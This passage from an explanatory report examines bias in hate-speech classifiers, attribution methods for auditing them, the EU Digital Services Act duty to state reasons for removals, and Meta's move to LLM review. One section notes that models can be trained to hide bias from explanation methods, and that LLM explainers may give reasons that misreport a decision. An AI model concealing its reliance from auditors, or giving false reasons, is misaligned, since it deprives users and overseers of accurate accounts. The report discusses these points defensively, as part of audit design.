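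A platform could easily make HateCheck's mistake. Its staff might assume that a policy covers immigrants, while a model that applies the policy literally leaves them out. Staff could find this problem by reading a single explanation that cites the missing word. The gap for women is harder to find because the policy is already correct.

### Over-flagging after matching the sentences

The results were different for harmless sentences. Across all of HateCheck, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 96 harmless templates that all seven groups share, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 7.8. Most other differences in over-flagging also shrank towards zero.

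Most of GLM's raw gap came from reclaimed slurs, which accounted for eight of its 13 wrong flags on sentences about Black people. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, so a comparison of matched sentences has to leave them out.

Leaving out sentences that have no counterpart for other groups makes sense when testing whether the model reacts to a group's name, but not when testing whose posts are removed. The finding that GLM treats matched sentences almost equally does not help a Black user who loses a post after writing a reclaimed slur to a friend. Wang and Song recognise this harm, but describe it as a failure to interpret how a group speaks rather than a reaction to the group itself. To reduce it, a platform needs to test the sentences its users write, including those with no counterpart.

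The matched comparison also can't detect a bias shared by all seven groups, because it compares them only with one another and none is a majority group such as men, white people or straight people. If a model raised the score of every sentence that mentioned any of the seven, their excess errors would all be zero. The swaps that Hartmann and colleagues ran would reveal such a bias, because those swaps compared minority terms with majority ones. GLM wrongly flagged few harmless sentences about most of the groups, so any shared bias in its verdicts is probably small.

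A model can make errors at the same rate for every group and still make too many. MiniMax, the model with the smallest gap for women, wrongly flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it. Some of its explanations mentioned the quotation but still gave the repeated derogatory phrase as the reason for flagging the sentence. These errors were spread evenly across the groups. An identity swap would not reveal the error if MiniMax flagged the post about the bus, because MiniMax would probably flag the same post about any other group.

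### Running the comparison on a platform

A platform could run this audit on its own system, but a classify-then-explain design doesn't produce all the records the audit needs. The models' errors about women were all statements they had not flagged, and the explainer receives only flagged posts. The platform would also have to request reasons for a sample of unflagged posts. If a separate model wrote those reasons, they would still reveal only that model's standards, not the classifier's.

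Comparing verdicts was enough to find the gaps of 8.3 and 4.4 points, without any explanations. The explanations can then suggest causes to test. When dozens of them call attacks on women "personal", for instance, developers can remove "like you" from the sentences and check whether the verdicts change. If they don't, developers can rule out that cause.

The gaps may also differ in size on a real platform. HateCheck's sentences are short and blunt, while people who post abuse often use sarcasm, images or references that only some readers understand. Wang and Song tested no models from Western developers and used one basic prompt. Some of the failures are closely related, because HateCheck includes misspelled versions of its own sentences and Hy4 often missed both the original and the misspelled version. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the reported ranges.

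The researchers sorted the reasons by keyword and report no check against human readers. One pattern for "personal" wording was "an individual", which could also match a reason describing an attack on an individual because of their religion. A platform with thousands of reasons might have to rely on keywords too, but one person could read Hy4's 30 missed templates in perhaps an hour.

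## Using explanations to find and reduce bias

An identity swap shows whether a group's name changes a classifier's output. Another way to look for bias is to use a word-attribution method, which measures how much each word in a post contributed to the score, and check whether words such as "Muslim" or "woman" contributed a lot. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by comparing 16 variants of these methods on two sets of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, which the researchers trained on the comments, and three small LLMs, which they prompted.

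The researchers found that attributions can be used to identify biased predictions and to reduce bias during training, but not to choose the fairest of several models.

### How a method scores each word

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. It hides one word at a time, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. Suppose a classifier gives the post about the bus a score of 0.87, which is invented, like the other numbers here.

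| Hidden word | New score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| vermin | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| called | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| nobody | 0.90 | −0.03 |

This classifier reacted far more to the name of the group than to the insult. "Nobody" has a negative attribution because the score rose when the word was removed.

Gradient methods calculate how much the score would move if the classifier's internal representation of a word changed slightly. That representation is a list of hundreds of numbers, so the method has to combine hundreds of results into one. An average can hide a large effect, since 3 and −3 average to 0. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, gives 4.2 for the same pair but does not show whether the word raised or lowered the score. Attention methods use the weights a model gives to different words when it combines information from them.

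### Identity words and individual unfairness

The researchers defined a classifier's reliance on identity words as the attribution of the identity word in the comment. If a comment had several identity words, they used the one with the largest effect in either direction. For the post about the bus, reliance is 0.46.

They compared this with individual unfairness, which measures how much the score depends on which group the comment names. If *s*(*x*) is the probability the classifier gives to its verdict on comment *x*, and *x*ₕ is the same comment about another group *h*, then

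individual unfairness = | *s*(*x*) − average of *s*(*x*ₕ) over the other groups |.

Suppose the post scores 0.87 with "Muslims", 0.49 with "Christians" and 0.79 with "Jews". The last two scores average 0.64, which is 0.23 below the first, so individual unfairness is 0.23, or 23 points. Wang and Song also swapped groups, but they counted wrong verdicts, whereas this measure detects score changes that don't alter the verdict.

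A classifier can rely heavily on a word without scoring groups differently. If the post scored 0.87 for all three religions, individual unfairness would be zero, but hiding the word could still lower the score by 0.46. High reliance is therefore a reason to investigate a verdict, but it does not prove that the classifier treats one group worse than another.

On Civil Comments, BERT's average unfairness was 3.2 points for race, 0.7 for gender and 1.3 for religion, much smaller than in the invented example.

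### Finding biased predictions

To test each method, the researchers calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness, ignoring its sign. A correlation of 1 would mean reliance predicts unfairness perfectly. The table gives results for race on Civil Comments. The last column gives comprehensiveness, the standard test of faithfulness, which measures how much the score falls after removing the words a method ranks highest.

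| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| DecompX, which traces each word through the model | 0.40 | | 16.1 |
| KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

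The best methods were useful for BERT. For Qwen3-4B, an LLM, the best correlation was only 0.32, but that was enough to rank its classifications roughly. When the researchers ranked 4,000 of them by the L2 gradient method, individual unfairness averaged 5.02 points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. A platform could inspect the top half more closely and miss little unfairness by skipping the rest.

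Faithfulness did not determine how useful a method was. DecompX was the most faithful method for BERT but was worse than attention at finding biased predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests cover every word in a comment, while this task depends only on the identity words. The tests also delete words, whereas individual unfairness is measured by replacing one group with another. The low comprehensiveness of occlusion without direction may be partly an artefact, because the method ranks words that raise the score alongside words that lower it, and the effects of deleting both can cancel out. A platform should test a method on its intended task rather than choose it by its faithfulness score.

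The methods also don't need a complete list of identity words. The researchers normally used 222 words for each gender, but detection hardly changed when they measured reliance on only a handful of pronouns.

In a small human study, annotators saw the attributions for 48 comments about race and rated how much each verdict seemed to rely on bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when the attributions came from occlusion that ignored direction, but at only 0.12 when they came from one L2 gradient method. The annotators nevertheless found that method's explanations the easiest to understand.

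Attributions may help less with hate speech that a classifier has missed. *Beyond Accuracy* applied two attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to a RoBERTa classifier that wrongly flagged 118 of 4,000 comments and missed 120. In the examples it discusses, wrong flags often came from a single strong word, while the attributions for misses were weak and spread across the comment. The paper did not measure how common these patterns were or compare groups.

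### Why this does not identify the fairer model

The researchers tested whether a company choosing between classifiers can assume that the one with lower average reliance is fairer. They used seven versions of BERT and four ways of prompting Qwen3-4B, some of them designed to reduce bias. They ranked the classifiers by average reliance, measured on one set of comments, and by individual unfairness, measured on another.

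No attribution method consistently did as well as swapping the groups in the first set of comments and measuring unfairness there. For Qwen3-4B, swapping put all four versions in the right order. Swapping also often takes less compute than calculating attributions.

An invented example shows how a method can work within each model and still fail between them.

| Comment | Model A: reliance | Model A: unfairness | Model B: reliance | Model B: unfairness |
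|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Average | 0.30 | 6 | 0.60 | 3 |

Within each model, reliance predicts unfairness perfectly. Yet model B relies on identity words twice as much as model A and is half as unfair. This could happen if B reacts to any mention of religion and A mainly to mentions of Muslims. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change the way a model's attributions work, so the same reliance score can mean different things in two versions of a model.

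### Asking a language model about bias

A platform that already has an LLM explainer could ask it whether a verdict was biased. The researchers tried this on the same 4,000 verdicts by Qwen3-4B, asking both Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. Using GPT-OSS-120B resembles classify-then-explain, because the model judging the verdict had not made it.

Each model answered yes or no to whether stereotypes had influenced the verdict. In a separate test, it listed the five words that had most influenced the verdict, and the researchers counted the verdict as biased if the list included an identity word.

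| Judge | Verdicts marked as biased | Average unfairness if marked | Average unfairness if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| L2 gradient method, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B reported bias in only 86 of its verdicts, and those were among its fairest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the 3,601 verdicts it labeled unbiased were nearly as unfair as the average.

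The fairest comparison is between the five-word lists and the gradient method, since all three marked about half of the verdicts. The verdicts that GPT-OSS-120B's lists left unmarked had an average unfairness of 1.65 points, compared with 0.09 for those the gradient method left unmarked, so someone who relied on the lists would miss far more bias.

The researchers did not test paragraphs like those an explainer writes for moderators, or models that reason before answering. A stronger LLM's explanations might be more accurate, but they would still be guesses. Occlusion needs only the classifier's scores, so a platform could use it even on a service it buys from another company.

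### Penalising reliance during training

If attributions can show that a classifier relies too much on identity words, developers can train it to rely on them less. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, developed an early version of this. Their BERT classifier had flagged a *New York Times* sentence which said that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". They added a penalty to its training:

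total loss = classification loss + α × sum of (attribution of each identity word)².

Training adjusts the classifier to minimize the total loss. If α is 1, an attribution of 0.46 adds 0.21 to the loss, while an attribution of 0.10 adds only 0.01. Relying on other evidence therefore lowers the loss.

Their main method, "sampling and occlusion", also varies the neighbouring words and averages the results. It penalises the effect an identity word has by itself, but still lets the classifier learn that the word is hateful in certain combinations. A simpler option is to delete identity words, but a classifier can't recognise an attack on a group if the group's name has been removed.

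Kennedy and colleagues trained their classifiers on posts from Gab. They then tested them for false positives on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned identity groups, assuming that the articles were harmless. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*.

| Training | Articles left alone: original | Articles left alone: repeat | Hateful posts caught: original | Hateful posts caught: repeat |
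|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.8% | 70.5% | 66.8% | 57.7% |
| Identity words deleted | 89.8% | 84.4% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| Occlusion penalty | 89.4% | 90.2% | 69.7% | 60.3% |
| Sampling and occlusion, weak penalty | 83.2% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

Both teams found that the occlusion penalty greatly reduced wrong flags on news articles, but it also lowered precision on Gab, from 70% to 61% in the original study and from 65% to 50% in the repeat. The evidence for sampling and occlusion is less consistent. With a stronger penalty, Kennedy and colleagues raised the share of articles left unflagged to 90.1%, but Purohit and colleagues report no result for that setting on Gab. On posts from the Stormfront forum, the stronger penalty raised the share from 92.3% to 95.4% in the original study but lowered it from 91.9% to 90.9% in the repeat.

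The Saarland researchers tried similar penalties with several attribution methods. The penalties most consistently reduced the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed. With Integrated Gradients, for example, the gap between comments about Black people and comments about white people fell from 8.9 points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. Individual unfairness fell less, from 3.6 points to 3.0.

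Dimanov and colleagues (2020) had found that reducing reliance could make a model less accurate and less fair. Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to balancing accuracy against fairness when choosing the strength of the penalty, whereas Dimanov and colleagues considered only accuracy.

A simpler technique adds copies of the training comments with the groups swapped. This reduced BERT's individual unfairness for race from 3.2 points to 0.5, but the gap in misses between the two groups grew from 10 points to 18, and the gap in wrong flags grew from 0.5 to 5.9. A classifier can treat swapped sentences almost identically and still make more mistakes about one group, because people write different things about different groups.

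Combining swapped copies with one of the gradient penalties brought individual unfairness almost to zero. The researchers do not report the accuracy of these combined models. A classifier that ignored identity words would also have zero individual unfairness, but it would struggle to tell an attack on Muslims from an attack on a football team.

### Whether a model can hide its reliance

Penalizing attributions might lower them without making a model any fairer, because language models mix information between words as they process a text. A classifier could pick up the meaning of "Muslims" from its representation of a neighbouring word and give the word itself almost no attention. Several research teams showed in 2020 that developers can deliberately train models to hide bias from explanation methods.

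To see whether this had happened, Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test on BERT models they had trained with penalties to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most of the L2 methods still found the biased predictions. Attention became much less reliable, especially when the penalty also used attention. Integrated Gradients did worse on models trained with gradient penalties.

A platform should therefore audit a model with a different method from the one it used in training, and check the results with identity swaps. The models in this test had learned to rely less on identity words, but nobody had tried to make them deceptive, so the test can't show whether occlusion would expose a model built to pass an audit.

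### Training on words that people marked

Developers can show a classifier which words people considered evidence of hate, instead of telling it which words to rely on less. In *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022) used posts from HateXplain in which people had marked this evidence. They hid half of the marks and trained BERT to predict them from the rest, then trained it to classify posts.

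Each of the three bias scores is based on the chance that the classifier ranks a toxic post above a harmless one. In the first, both posts mention the same group. In the second, only the harmless post mentions the group, so a low score is a sign that the classifier wrongly flags harmless posts that mention it. In the third, only the toxic post mentions the group, so a low score is a sign that the classifier misses toxic posts that mention it. The table combines the results for ten groups, and a perfect score is 100.

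| Training | Same group | Wrong flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 76.2 | 70.9 | 75.7 |
| Extra practice predicting hidden words | 79.0 | 67.7 | 80.9 |
| Attention matched to human marks | 80.7 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Predicting hidden human marks | 81.5 | 74.8 | 85.4 |

Predicting hidden marks gave the best scores, but extra training on the same posts without marks also improved two of the three scores. The marks seem to matter most for wrong flags, where training without them made the score worse.

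*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports a less encouraging result. Stronger training on human marks made the model's explanations much more like human ones, raising the overlap between its attention and those marks from 0.02 to as much as 0.57. The same-group bias score did not improve, staying between 71 and 72 throughout.

The paper's model had a lower same-group score than standard BERT, which had scored 76.2 in earlier work. The paper attributes the difference to training on marks, but its model scored about the same without them, so the difference probably comes from something else in the set-up.

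In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2025) reported that matching the model's attention to human marks raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.84 in English and from 0.83 to 0.85 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They did not compare errors across groups.

*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a follow-up posted in July, did make that comparison for English. It also says that the Hinglish dataset has no human marks, which contradicts the other paper and makes the Hinglish results hard to interpret. The table converts the follow-up's error rates into numbers of posts. "Before" is the model trained without marks, and "after" is the model trained with them.

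| Group mentioned | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after | Hateful or offensive posts missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 33 | 34 | 19 | 15 |
| LGBT | 50 | 22 | 22 | 17 | 23 |
| Muslim | 34 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Jewish | 20 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Other | 70 | 33 | 38 | 18 | 15 |

The paper highlights that the false-positive rate for posts about Muslims fell from 44% to 32%, but this is a difference of four posts. False positives rose by five in the "other" category, and the model missed six more hateful or offensive posts about LGBT people.

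The paper reports that the false-positive rate fell from 33% to 27% across all posts that mention an identity group. That is more promising, but the five categories show no such fall. The two models also have identical error rates on 1,129 posts that mention no group, which is very unlikely for models trained in different ways and may be a copying error.

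## The EU duty to state reasons for a removal

Retraining a classifier can reduce its wrong flags, but some people will still lose harmless posts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services of every size to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" for restricting their content.

Article 17 of the Act covers removing a post, making it less visible, stopping payments for it, and suspending or closing an account. The platform must provide a statement of reasons whether software or a moderator made the decision. The main exceptions are bulk commercial spam and users whose contact details the platform doesn't have.

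The platform must tell the user what it did, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or contractual rule the post broke and why, and how to challenge the decision. This explanation must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and the user must be able to use it to seek redress. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the Act sets no benchmark for how specific the explanation must be, which leaves much of the choice to the platforms.

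The platform has to disclose whether software detected the post and what part software played in the decision to remove it, but it doesn't have to explain how the software works. Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act comes closer to requiring that. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the article entitles people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

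### A statement for the post about the bus

Suppose software flagged the post about the bus, and a hurried reviewer missed that its author was quoting someone and applied the platform's Rule 4, which bans comparing people to vermin because of their religion. A statement that met Article 17 could read as follows.

| What Article 17 requires | What the platform could write |
|---|---|
| The restriction, where it applies and for how long | "We have permanently removed your post of 3 December throughout the EU." |
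| The facts relied on | "Your post contains the words 'called Muslims vermin'. We found it through our own checks, not a user's report." |
| The use of automated means | "Software detected the post. A member of staff read it and decided to remove it." |
| The rule, and why the post breaks it | "Rule 4 bans comparing people to vermin because of their religion. We read your post as making that comparison." |
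| Ways to challenge the decision | "You can complain to us free of charge within six months, go to a certified dispute settlement body, or go to court." |

The decision is wrong, but the statement probably complies because it accurately reports how the platform reached that decision. It also shows the woman the reviewer's mistake, so she can reply that the comparison was the man's, not hers.

### When the classifier applied no rule

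Now suppose that no reviewer saw the post. The platform automatically removes everything its classifier scores above 0.80, and this post scored 0.87. An LLM then wrote, "Your post compares Muslims to vermin, which breaks Rule 4." The classifier learned from labelled posts and never received the text of Rule 4. Whether the LLM's explanation meets the duty depends on what the law means by "reasons".

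On one reading, Article 17 requires the platform to state the actual ground of its decision, because it refers to the facts and the contractual ground that the platform "relied on". Here the facts were a score and a threshold, but the paragraph mentions neither, and its account of the cause is only a guess.

A platform could answer that it, not the classifier, made the decision. It installed the classifier to enforce Rule 4 and chose the threshold, so it relied on Rule 4 for every post above 0.80. This is a fair argument for naming the rule, although it is weaker if the classifier learned from a dataset with a different definition of hate speech. But Article 17 also requires an explanation of why the post breaks the rule. The argument does not provide one, and nobody had considered that question when the platform removed the post.

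The platform could also object that human moderators often judge a post in seconds and find their reasons afterwards, which is probably true. But a moderator who can't find a reason can still leave the post up, whereas an explainer that runs after the removal can't prevent it.

On the other reading, the law requires an account that the user can contest. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool that helps users understand decisions and potentially challenge them. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, argues in its complaint about Facebook's statements, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), that users must be able to understand the key factual basis for a decision. The LLM's paragraph does fairly well by this standard. Unlike a score alone, it identifies a phrase and a rule, so the woman can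 answer that she was quoting.

However, she can only contest the reason she receives. If the classifier flags any negative sentence containing "Muslims", she may win her appeal about vermin and still have her next post removed for the same hidden cause. The platform could also respond to a successful rebuttal by generating a different reason.

Article 17 supports both readings, because it requires a platform to state the facts it relied on and to give information that makes redress possible. Nothing in it suggests that a platform may choose between the two readings. The table applies both readings to three designs.

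| Design | Does the statement give the actual ground? | Can the user contest it? |
|---|---|---|
| The platform reports only the score and threshold | Partly, but it does not explain why the post breaks a rule | Hardly |
| An LLM explains the removal afterwards | Not reliably | Yes, but the real cause may stay hidden |
| An LLM checks the post against Rule 4 before removal and can clear it | Largely, because the check is part of the decision | Yes |

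The third design costs little more to run than the second, because an explainer already reads every flagged post. The LLM might still misreport its reasoning or wrongly clear a hateful post. But the platform could truthfully tell the user that it had checked the post against the rule before removing it.

A platform that keeps the second design could at least state the recorded facts (the score, the threshold and the absence of human review) and present the LLM's paragraph separately, as a later assessment of the post. On a literal reading, Article 17 does not require the platform to disclose that an LLM wrote the paragraph, because the duty covers automated means used "in taking the decision" and the LLM had no part in the decision.

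### Complaints and the limit on automation

Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain through the platform's own system. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the post broke no rule, and must give reasons for its answer. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't base them solely on automated means. The Act doesn't apply these two requirements to the original removal.

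A complaint can therefore supply what a generated reason lacks, because someone finally has to consider whether the post breaks Rule 4. This only helps people who complain. If users complained about the removal of 5% of the 19,800 wrongly flagged posts in the earlier example, the other 18,810 would stay down without anyone having applied a rule to them.

The Act doesn't define how much supervision is enough, so an LLM could draft the answer to a complaint and a staff member could approve it in a few seconds. The supervision requirement matters more as companies such as Meta hand review work to language models.

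*Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a study of LLM moderation and human rights from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation, takes a stricter view. Wisniak (2025) argues in it that LLMs could help sort complaints but should not make substantive decisions about them. If software judges appeals against decisions made by software, it could repeatedly confirm the same error. Sorting can also amount to deciding, for example if the LLM marks complaints as groundless and staff approve those assessments in bulk.

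Wisniak does see uses for generated explanations. An LLM could point to the moments in an hour-long video that may break a rule, so the user can correct them or write a better-informed appeal. Human moderators rarely have time for this. But LLM explanations may misrepresent the decision or the policy behind it, and a user given a false reason may be unable to seek a remedy properly. Responsibility is also harder to assign when a platform uses another company's model, and Wisniak asks whether the platform or the model's provider should correct errors. Article 17 at least places the duty to give the user reasons on the platform.

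### What platforms report to the public database

Under Article 24, online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database opened in September 2023 for the largest platforms and has covered others since February 2024. The smallest companies are exempt from this duty and from Article 20, but not from Article 17.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements of reasons that 16 platforms had submitted over ten days in November 2023. Platforms cited their own terms of service in 99.8% of the statements and a law in 0.2%. The database has a mandatory field of up to 5,000 characters for the facts behind each decision. Most platforms filled it with stock text.

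| Platform | What it entered as the facts | Share of its statements |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | A paragraph listing the kinds of information it considers | 99.5% |
| TikTok | "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations" | 98.5% |
| Facebook and Instagram | One of two sentences, for content or for accounts | 100% |

Facebook and Instagram explained their decisions on content with the sentence "This content was determined to violate terms of use". Facebook always cited section 3.2 of its terms as the rule violated. If it had removed the post about the bus, the entry would not have shown that the problem was hate speech. TikTok was more specific, giving "Hate Speech and Hateful Behaviors" as the ground for 8% of its removals under its own terms.

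Kaushal and colleagues question whether stock text can meet the duty to be clear and specific, but leave the legal answer open. Their figures come from an early period, and more than half of the statements concerned Google Shopping, so the overall percentages are weak evidence about social media. The researchers also did not compare the database entries with the notices users received, which may have contained more detail. For example, the notice must include the user's options for redress, but the database has no field for them.

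Part of the vagueness may come from the database's design. Each entry needs one of 17 categories, and a post removed for hate speech would fit both "illegal or harmful speech" and "other violation of the provider's terms". Ranucci and colleagues found that the second category's official subheadings overlap with several more specific categories. They also write that over 99.8% of statements use this catch-all category, but the figure comes from Kaushal and colleagues, who counted statements that cited any of a platform's own terms, including specific hate speech rules.

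Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort passages from 447 policy documents, covering 31 services, into the database's categories. On a sample of 75 passages, only 30% of the categories it assigned matched those chosen by a human annotator. The annotator was one of the researchers and had no legal training, and the categories overlap, so not every mismatch was the model's mistake. Even so, the result suggests that a platform risks citing the wrong rule if it decides on a removal first and has an LLM pick the rule afterwards.

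Ranucci and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which Aspromonte and others used LLMs to make statements more informative, explaining database entries by retrieving relevant sections of a platform's terms. This can help a reader find the likely rule, but it adds no information about how the platform decided. If platforms filled the database this way, their entries would look far more specific but would reflect the actual decision process no more faithfully.

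The underlying problem predates LLM explanations. Wagner and others (2024), cited by Ranucci and colleagues, found that one platform's written terms accounted for only a fraction of its removals.

### How platforms report automation

The database records separately whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. In the statements Kaushal and colleagues studied, TikTok reported that most of its decisions were fully automated, while X and LinkedIn reported that none were. X also reported no automated detection.

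These answers do not always match what platforms publish elsewhere. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared these with the transparency reports the Act also requires and found the most inconsistencies at X. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their reports but entered no fully automated decisions in the database.

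Platforms may be using different definitions of an automated decision. If a reviewer confirms a software flag without reading much of the post, one company might call the decision partly automated and another might not call it automated at all. The difference matters to users because, if the notices they received matched the database, people whose posts software had removed by itself would not have learned that no one had read them.

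### How far outsiders can check the entries

The database leaves out the posts to protect privacy, so researchers can't tell whether a removed post was hateful or whether the stated reason fits it. The entry for the woman's post would look the same as one for a post that really did call Muslims vermin.

They can look for entries that contradict themselves or other records. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found statements from TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn that gave a moderation date earlier than the date the content appeared. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reports that many early problems persist, including vague categories and optional fields that platforms leave empty.

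In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the transparency reports, which made them easier to compare with the database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first of these reports against 630.27 million statements from the second half of 2025. All eight platforms had problems with the format, timeliness, consistency and completeness of their data. Some had used different procedures for the reports and the database and so submitted conflicting information.

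Such checks can reveal errors, but a consistent entry may still be false. An auditor also cannot use the database to test whether a generated reason is faithful, because the database gives no access to the classifier.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission's main case on appeals has been against Meta. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. On 30 November 2026, it made Meta's promised changes legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

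EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that users who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. People who want to report illegal content will reach the form within two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 that Meta had required.

The woman on the bus needs the appeal form's text box to write "I was quoting him." Without it, even a perfect statement of reasons would be of little use to her. However, none of the listed commitments requires Meta to make its statements of reasons more specific.

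Other parts of the investigation continue. On 3 December, the European Commission criticised Meta's handling of scam advertisements, including its tools for reporting them, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If the Commission confirms these preliminary findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission had issued two fines under the Act by June 2026, neither for inadequate statements of reasons. It first fined X €120 million. Fabbri (2026) notes in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission did not publish that decision, which became public only when a US congressional committee released it. The Commission then fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over its assessment of risks from illegal products, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the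 lead* reports.

There is little public evidence on how well complaints work. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites a study by the German organisation HateAid in which 24% of internal complaints about a negative decision succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The study followed people who had reported illegal content, so these figures do not measure how often users get wrongly removed posts restored.

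National regulators can also enforce Article 17. Germany's regulator opened proceedings against eBay in January 2026 and identified infringements, including in its statements of reasons to users. eBay can respond and correct the problems before the regulator orders changes or imposes penalties.

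## Meta in 2026, where language models take over human review

Meta's classifiers have flagged posts on Facebook and Instagram for years, and human reviewers then checked many of them. LLMs now do much of that checking, so they affect which posts stay up, unlike an explainer that runs after the decision.

### From clearing queues to replacing reviewers

Meta started by giving LLMs a limited task. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was testing LLMs it had trained on its Community Standards, the rules for its platforms. It also used LLMs to take posts out of the queue for human review when the company was very confident that they broke no rule. An error in this step could leave a hateful post up but would not remove a harmless one.

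In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been wrong, not counting its action against large spam attacks. To reduce mistakes, it began requiring more confidence before removing content in January 2025 and, in some cases, several layers of review. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March.

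In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) set out a plan to move to newer LLMs over "the next few years" and reduce human review wherever software could do the work. Meta (2026) announced the plan more widely on 19 March, in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*. Meta said it would rely less on outside companies for enforcement. Its existing systems covered about 80 languages, and the new ones would cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online. In early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also gave results for scams, impersonation and stolen accounts, but none for hate speech.

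In what Meta calls "AI-first enforcement", a model takes over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing systems in all of Meta's tests, according to the company's companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

The change was already further along than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had taken over half of all requests for human review, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the takeover of the first half to 2025, which would be before the March announcement.

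These figures refer to requests, not staff, despite the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Suppose classifiers flag 1,000 posts, settle 800 and send 200 to people. If LLMs handle half of those 200 requests, people judge 100 posts. If LLMs handle 90%, people judge 20, and the share of flagged posts that people review falls from 20% to 2%. The number of reviewers might fall more slowly, because the remaining 20 posts would probably be the hardest.

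Meta also cut 8,000 jobs in May, including some in the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The Financial Times' sources said automation would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies that cost is the motive and says the aim is better quality.

### Who decides, and who writes the reason

If Meta's classifier flags the post about the bus, an LLM may now review it instead of a person. This could help the woman who wrote the post, because an LLM is more likely than a classifier to recognise that she is quoting someone. If the LLM does recognise this, it can clear the post before anyone has to explain a removal.

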